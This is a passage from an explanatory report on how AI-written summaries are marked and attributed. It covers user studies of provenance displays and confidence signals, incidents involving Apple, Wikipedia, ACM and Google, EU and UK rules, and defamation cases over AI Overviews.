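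*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that organises source passages by claim. When a reader clicks a cited sentence in an AI answer, the display lists the sentence's atomic claims. When the reader selects a claim, coloured bars show how many passages are for and against it across all the papers the answer cites. The reader can then open a passage in the original paper, next to a short AI explanation of how it bears on the claim.

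The bars also separate first-hand evidence, where a paper reports its own results, from second-hand evidence, where it cites another paper. Readers can often open a second-hand passage to see extracts from the cited paper, which could help them avoid counting the same evidence twice. GPT-5.1 sorts the passages. In a preliminary check, it was mostly right about whether they supported a claim but less reliable about whether the evidence was first-hand.

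The researchers tested the display on 15 graduate or medical students. Each had ten minutes to review the evidence for one claim with the new display and ten minutes to do the same for another claim with ChatDOC, a tool for asking questions about a set of papers. ChatDOC had the same papers, so it was a tougher comparison than ordinary links would have been. Afterwards, participants rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average of 4.00 after the new display and 2.87 after ChatDOC. The grades for faithfulness to the evidence were also 4.00 and 2.87.

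A difference that large is impressive for such a small study, though it depends on one grader, two claims and readers who were used to scientific papers. Participants also used the display to open passages in the original papers a median of 20 times in ten minutes. They read sources more closely than participants in any other study in this group, but they had a specific assignment and had just practised with the tool.

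In a memory test, participants judged whether items had appeared in their sources. They were correct on 51% of items after using the new display, compared with 17% after using ChatDOC. That comparison is less fair because the researchers chose the items from evidence that the new display had shown. They acknowledge this, and intended the test mainly to check that people had read the evidence.

The current version is too slow for a public search engine and needed some human help to find papers. The study tested the display as a whole, so it can't show whether the claims, the bars or the passages produced the effect. Separating the claims might also help readers notice the model's additions, but nobody has tested that with this display.

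### Confidence ratings and source icons

Passages take time to read, so chatbot makers might prefer a small signal beside each answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people and surveyed 1,000, then ran an experiment with 5,151 in June 2025. All participants were AI users in the United States. Much of the research team worked at Meta.

Each person in the experiment saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, solving a physics problem or dosing a blood-pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong, some dangerously so. For the drug, the correct starting dose was 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong answer was 500 mg. Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw a confidence rating in one of three formats, a row of source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

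On a five-point scale, people rated correct answers 3.78 for accuracy and wrong answers 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence signal, high confidence raised the rating from 3.62 to 3.77. The signal made about as much difference as whether the answer was right. The researchers had assigned high and low confidence regardless of correctness, so, as expected, the signal raised ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts.

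This is the opposite of the provenance-density study, where the signal was always right. The evidence panel also had a much larger effect, moving ratings by about 40% of the scale, compared with about 4% for the confidence signals. A panel reporting "5/5" verified claims may be more convincing than the words "high confidence". The participants and texts also differed, so the design of the signal may not fully explain the difference.

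Source icons and simple confidence labels produced slightly more trust than percentages did. People saw only screenshots and couldn't open the sources, so the icons could affect only how trustworthy the answer looked. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer made a significant difference to trust. By then they didn't need a signal to judge the answer, so signals may still affect trust when people have to decide for themselves.

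In the interviews, some people understood 85% as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of it that was right or the share based on the cited source. One person assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, which would make checking it again seem pointless. Companies could reduce this confusion by stating what the number measures, though that wouldn't make the number accurate.

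Several people preferred extracts from the source. As one of them put it, "it's saying exactly which part was taken from the source".

### Whether readers can spot an addition

Irons and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a design can help people catch errors. In their study, passages and full articles worked much better than explanations written to defend the answer. Specific corrections and accurate evidence panels also help people reject false content, but a person or system has to identify that content first. Attribution Gradients helped people restate a claim more accurately, which is promising but doesn't show that they caught more errors. AI labels, general warnings, confidence ratings and source icons mainly changed trust.

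Readers in these studies weren't asked to tell source claims from model additions. Irons and colleagues came closest, because their participants compared each answer with an article. But the answers were either correct according to the article or deliberately wrong. None was a true statement that the article didn't contain, so the study can't show whether people would notice an accurate addition.

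A direct test could show people a summary containing source claims and model additions, some true and some false, and ask whether the source supports each claim and whether the claim is true. A useful provenance label would help people judge more accurately what the source supports, especially for true additions, while a design that only makes people more suspicious would lower their belief in every claim.

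The labels in such a test should be wrong about as often as those of a real system. Otherwise, the experiment would have the same limitation as the evidence panel and show only that readers believe labels that are always right.

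## Product decisions and legal rules on marking AI summaries

Companies and lawmakers have had to decide how to mark AI summaries without a direct test of whether any mark helps readers spot claims the model added. Since late 2024, several well-known services have put AI text where readers expected writing by a journalist, an encyclopedia editor or a scientist. New rules in the European Union and Britain now apply to some of this text. Most of these products and rules mark who wrote a text but not where each claim in it came from.

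### False alerts beside the BBC's logo

Apple Intelligence, the AI system on recent iPhones, can condense an app's notifications into a single line. In December 2024 it turned a BBC headline into "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". The BBC had not reported that Mangione, the suspect in the killing of a health insurance executive, had shot himself. Willison (2024) also recorded an alert that changed a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, into "Netanyahu arrested".

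The false Mangione alert appeared beside the BBC's logo, according to Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors*, so people glancing at their phones would have taken it for the BBC's own work. After the BBC complained, Apple first promised a clearer label. iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment* quotes Apple as saying that an update would "further clarify when the text being displayed is summarization provided by Apple Intelligence".

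In January 2025 Apple suspended its AI summaries for news and entertainment apps. Silicon Republic reported that Apple would put future summaries in italics, warn users that the feature was unfinished and prone to error, and let them switch it off for individual apps from the lock screen.

Italics show that software wrote the line. They are more useful on a line with only one claim than on a long answer, because the reader knows exactly which claim to doubt. But "*Netanyahu arrested*" still looks like a shortened New York Times report, and a reader would have to open the app to learn that the newspaper had reported only a warrant.

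Willison concluded that language models should not write headline summaries without human review. Such review would be hard to arrange here because, as Willison understood it, a small model on the phone wrote each alert, so no editor could have seen it before the user did.

### An "unverified" label on Wikipedia

In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, paused a trial of AI summaries at the top of articles. Each summary had a yellow "unverified" label, and readers had to click to expand the summary, according to Wiggers (2025) in *Wikipedia pauses AI-generated summaries pilot after editors protest*.

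The foundation had a reasonable aim. A spokesperson quoted in *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* said the two-week, opt-in experiment used an open model from Cohere and was meant to make complex articles easier for people with different reading levels. According to heise online's *Wikipedia*, earlier efforts to simplify Wikipedia had limited success, partly because volunteers had to rewrite finished articles in simple words.

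Editors objected almost at once. 404 Media quotes one who feared "immediate and irreversible harm" to readers and to Wikipedia's reputation. Accounts differ on how many readers had seen the summaries by then. heise online describes an earlier experiment with a few people and a planned test on the mobile site, which the foundation called off just over a week after announcing it.

"Unverified" was a better label than "Made with AI" because it told readers that nobody had checked the text. But it was a single warning for the whole summary, which would have appeared above the article. Wikipedia's articles already mark individual statements, with footnotes for sources and a "citation needed" tag where a source is missing. That tag is close to a label for additions, which GenProve doesn't have.

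### AI summaries in front of authors' abstracts

Just before the 2025 holidays, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, added AI summaries to the pages of papers in its large online library. At first the summary appeared by default, and readers had to select a tab to see the authors' abstract, according to WS-DL's *If LLMs Can Write Abstracts* (2026), a post on a research group's blog. WS-DL supports the ACM's wider plan to make its papers free to read but thinks this part of it started badly.

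One person who checked several of the summaries reported subtle errors that could mislead even experts. One person's check is too little evidence to estimate an error rate, but showing the summaries by default would have been questionable even if they were accurate. An abstract is already a compression of the paper, written by people who know the work and have to answer for it. With the AI version, readers were relying on a second compression that none of the authors had approved. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, most models also broadened the claims of the abstracts they summarised.

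Clicking a tab takes little effort, but readers rarely click through to sources, and many would presumably have read only the text they saw first.

### New headlines on other people's articles

Google has been using AI to rewrite headlines, the part of an article that most people read. It began testing this in late 2025 in Discover, a personalised feed for phone users, and has since tested it in ordinary search results.

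| Where | Point of the publisher's headline | Google's version |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | Valve's new games machine won't be priced like a console | "Steam Machine price revealed" |
| Discover | A faster type of wireless charger isn't worth buying for its speed | "Qi2 slows down older Pixels" |
| Search | A reporter tried the "cheat on everything" AI tool, and it didn't help | "'Cheat on everything' AI tool" |

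The article about Valve didn't reveal a price. The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* points out that Google itself tells publishers, in its rules for Discover, to avoid clickbait of this kind. Android Authority reported the charger headline, which turned buying advice into a claim that a phone had a fault.

The third headline would pass a claim-by-claim check because it contains nothing false and every word comes from the original. But it leaves out the reporter's finding that the tool didn't work, so it reads like an advertisement.

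Readers had little chance of noticing that Google had rewritten headlines. Discover showed the notice "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes" only after they tapped "See more", according to Particle.news' *Google Tests AI-Written Headlines in Discover, Replacing Publishers’ Titles*. Search Engine Journal found no disclosure on any of the rewritten headlines in Search.

Google has a partial defence for Discover. Android Authority later explained that the AI writes a title for a "trending topic" that several outlets have covered, so it doesn't strictly replace any one publisher's headline. But Google shows that title with one outlet's picture and a link to its story, so most readers would reasonably attribute the words to that outlet.

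Apple suspended its summaries after complaints, while Google kept its headlines. Google first called the Discover version a small experiment, then adopted it as policy in January 2026, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO*. The feed has since produced plainly wrong headlines, such as "US reverses foreign drone ban". Google also described its Search test as small and told reporters it had no plans to extend it.

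### AI-written text under EU law

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. Three of its duties matter for summaries:

- A company that provides an AI system must make sure people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious.
- The provider must also mark AI-written text in a way that software can detect.
- An organisation that uses AI to write text on matters of public interest, and publishes it to inform the public, must disclose that AI wrote it.

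Providers of systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). All three duties now apply to old and new systems.

An organisation is exempt from the duty to label published AI text if somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) require the reviewer to have relevant knowledge and at least check the facts. A spell-check isn't enough, and neither is a check by a second AI system followed by a quick look from an editor. If AI changes the substance of the text after the editor has approved it, the exemption no longer applies.

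The organisation should also publish the name and contact details of whoever is responsible. In effect, a person who vouches for the text can legally take the place of a label, much as Sparrow and Flenady would want.

Because of the exception, readers can't assume that a person wrote an unlabelled news summary. They also can't assume that an editor checked it against the source, since the editor's minimum duty is to check whether the facts are right. For example, an editor who confirmed from another study that the drug in the invented trial is well tolerated could publish that addition without an AI label.

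In June 2026, the Commission published a code of practice that gives companies practical steps for complying with the law. Independent experts developed the code (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*). SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) stresses that it is voluntary, though companies that don't sign may face closer scrutiny, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. Like the law, the code is meant to help people recognise content that AI generated or altered.

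### Whether a search summary counts

The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. But their examples make it possible to work out whether the drug-trial summary would need a visible AI label in different places.

| Where the summary appears | Must the publisher label the text? |
|---|---|
| A newspaper's website, with no human review | Yes |
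| The same website, after an editor has checked it and the newspaper has taken responsibility | No |
| A chatbot's reply that only one user can see | No, but the provider must make clear that the chatbot is AI |
| An AI Overview | Probably not |

The last answer is an inference. The duty covers only "published" text, which a fairly large and open-ended number of people can read, at the same time or one after another. The guidelines exclude a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. An Overview also appears in response to one person's search, and in Xu and colleagues' audit the wording almost always changed from one day to the next.

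A regulator could still take the opposite view. If Google shows the same stored answer to thousands of people who search for an election result on the same morning, that looks a lot like publishing.

The duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI is more likely to apply to Overviews. Under the guidelines, a single question followed by a single reply is an interaction, and search tools are excluded only if they retrieve information without generating any. But the guidelines also exclude some one-step tools, such as AI route planners, so it isn't certain that the duty applies. Whether it does may make little practical difference, because Google already labels the feature "AI Overview" on the page.

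Google's rewritten headlines may be a harder case for the company, because a headline in Discover can reach many people and one about a drone ban concerns public policy. If the duty to label published text applies, a notice behind "See more" probably wouldn't satisfy it. The guidelines require a label that people notice when they first see the text, and they rule out notices under layers of menus.

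Even if all these doubts were resolved against Google, readers would learn only that AI wrote the text. Article 50 doesn't require anyone to show that the 18% fall in pain came from the trial and that the model added the remark on tolerability.

### Britain's attribution rule for Google

The British rule deals more directly with sources. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Google had "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set rules for the company's conduct. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* contains the first of these rules, which came into force on 3 December 2026 and runs until October 2030.

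The rule lets publishers keep their pages out of Google's AI answers without losing their place in ordinary search results. It also requires Google to take "reasonable steps" to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and to give people a clear way to reach that content. Google may weigh this against the user's experience, page design and the diversity of sources. The attribution duty doesn't cover Gemini, Google's separate chatbot.

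Because the rule requires content to be attributed "accurately", it comes closer than anything in Article 50 to covering where each claim came from. If an Overview cites the trial report for "It is well tolerated", a remark the model added, the attribution is wrong, and Google should presumably take reasonable steps to prevent it. But the duty applies to publishers' content, so if the model adds the same remark without a link, Google has nothing to attribute and doesn't have to mark the remark as an addition.

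An earlier draft of the CMA's guidance referred to sources that had made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that it was hard to determine which sources had done so, and that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable ones. The CMA accepted that the phrase was ambiguous and technically difficult to apply, and dropped it.

Research on citations supports Google on this point, since even experiments that remove or alter pages can't always show whether a model used a particular page. The CMA still expects the final rule to help people understand "what sources informed an AI generated response". If Google chooses links because they agree with a finished sentence, those links may not show which sources informed it.

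The regulator also dropped a plan for Google to publish figures on how factual its AI answers are. It reasoned that publishing figures nobody could compare with its rivals' would put Google at a disadvantage, and it had seen no evidence that Google did worse than similar services. That is a sensible concern for a competition regulator, but readers lose an official figure they could have compared with the 11% of claims that failed in Xu and colleagues' audit.

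Google must still describe how it ensures and measures factuality and what it does about errors. In its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, the CMA also expects Google to explain how it chooses which content to attribute and how it monitors the accuracy of its attributions. Google can leave out commercially sensitive details if it tells the CMA what they are and why it has withheld them.

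Some publishers wanted a formal process for complaining about wrong attributions. The CMA considered that too burdensome for a company that indexes several billion websites. It pointed instead to Google's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and to publishers' right to withdraw affected pages.

Withdrawal seems a poor remedy for a false attribution because the publisher loses its link and readers lose the page that could have shown them the mistake. Google argued that withdrawing single pages wouldn't fix systemic errors, because its answers vary each time. The remedy is also incomplete for now, since the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gives Google three more months, until March 2027, to offer control over individual pages.

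The rule could improve the evidence on whether people open sources. Google has to tell each publisher how often its content appeared in AI answers and how often people clicked through, with AI Overviews and AI Mode combined. Dobler (2026) told website owners on 30 November to prepare for this data, in *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*. If enough publishers shared their figures, researchers would no longer have to estimate clicks from a few hundred people's browsing records. The rule is days old, so it is too early to judge how well Google is complying.

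### A warning about the wrong company

Defamation law can hold a company responsible for a single false sentence. In mid-2026 a court in Munich did this with an AI Overview.

The case involved the German publisher Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond. When people searched for either name with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the Overview answered, "Yes, [company] is known for dubious business practices". *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* reports that the answer also listed subscription traps and poor customer service. The answer drew on a real warning notice about a different company, according to UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney.

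ASIS International reports that the publishers sent Google a formal demand to stop, but Google didn't correct the text. In court, Google relied on the protection that German law gives to search engines, which aren't directly liable for other people's content unless they ignore notice of an obvious violation. It argued that it hadn't adopted the content of the Overview as its own. The court rejected this defence and ordered Google to remove the statements or pay a fine.

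TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* says the ruling appears to be the first to hold Google directly responsible for a false claim in an AI Overview. Google called the errors narrow and specific and planned to appeal, so a higher court may overturn the ruling.

The court in effect treated the sentence about "dubious business practices" as Google's claim, even though those words seemed to come from the web. A notice from a publisher or consumer group had apparently warned people about someone else, and Google's model had attached the warning to the wrong name. Anyone who opened the notice could have seen the mistake, but that didn't excuse it.

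A similar American case is moving more slowly. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview that described the company as facing a lawsuit from the state's attorney general. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, the complaint alleges that none of the pages Google cited reported such a lawsuit. Google moved the case to federal court, and in July 2025 Wolf River asked to have it sent back. *Defamation in the AI Age*, an undated article by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes that request as still undecided.

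These cases give companies a reason to prevent harmful additions, but they don't require any mark on a summary. They also protect the people a false claim defames, who are often not the people who read it. An added claim that a drug is well tolerated could mislead thousands of patients without defaming anyone.

### Whether links and disclaimers are enough

Companies usually defend their summaries by arguing that readers can see that AI wrote the text and can check the links. The academic publisher Elsevier made this argument after a trial of AI-written questions and answers about research papers. According to Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected*, one author complained that the AI text had "trashed" their work and had taken weeks to correct. An Elsevier spokeswoman replied that the company had clearly marked the text as AI-generated and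 had given readers links to the sources, "encouraging them to verify the AI content themselves". Elsevier removed the text when the trial ended.

This argument has some merit. Links let a careful reader check any claim, and marking every clause separately could make a page tiring to read. Google also told the CMA that it already has good commercial reasons to cite sources and get facts right, since people stop using a search engine they don't trust.

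However, most readers don't open the links, and the one short disclaimer that Spearing and colleagues tested didn't change trust or reliance. Elsevier's defence also leaves the checking to each reader, although the company could have done it once before publishing.

The EBU and the BBC ask for more. Alongside their audit of AI assistants, they published a toolkit on what makes a good answer to a news question. The audit's criteria for attribution require, above all, that an answer's cited sources support its claims.

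This standard applies to individual claims, unlike an AI label. It rules out attributing an inference or an addition to a publisher, but doesn't specify how to mark either one. Perplexity's false attribution to the Georgian broadcaster would fail the standard even with links or warnings.
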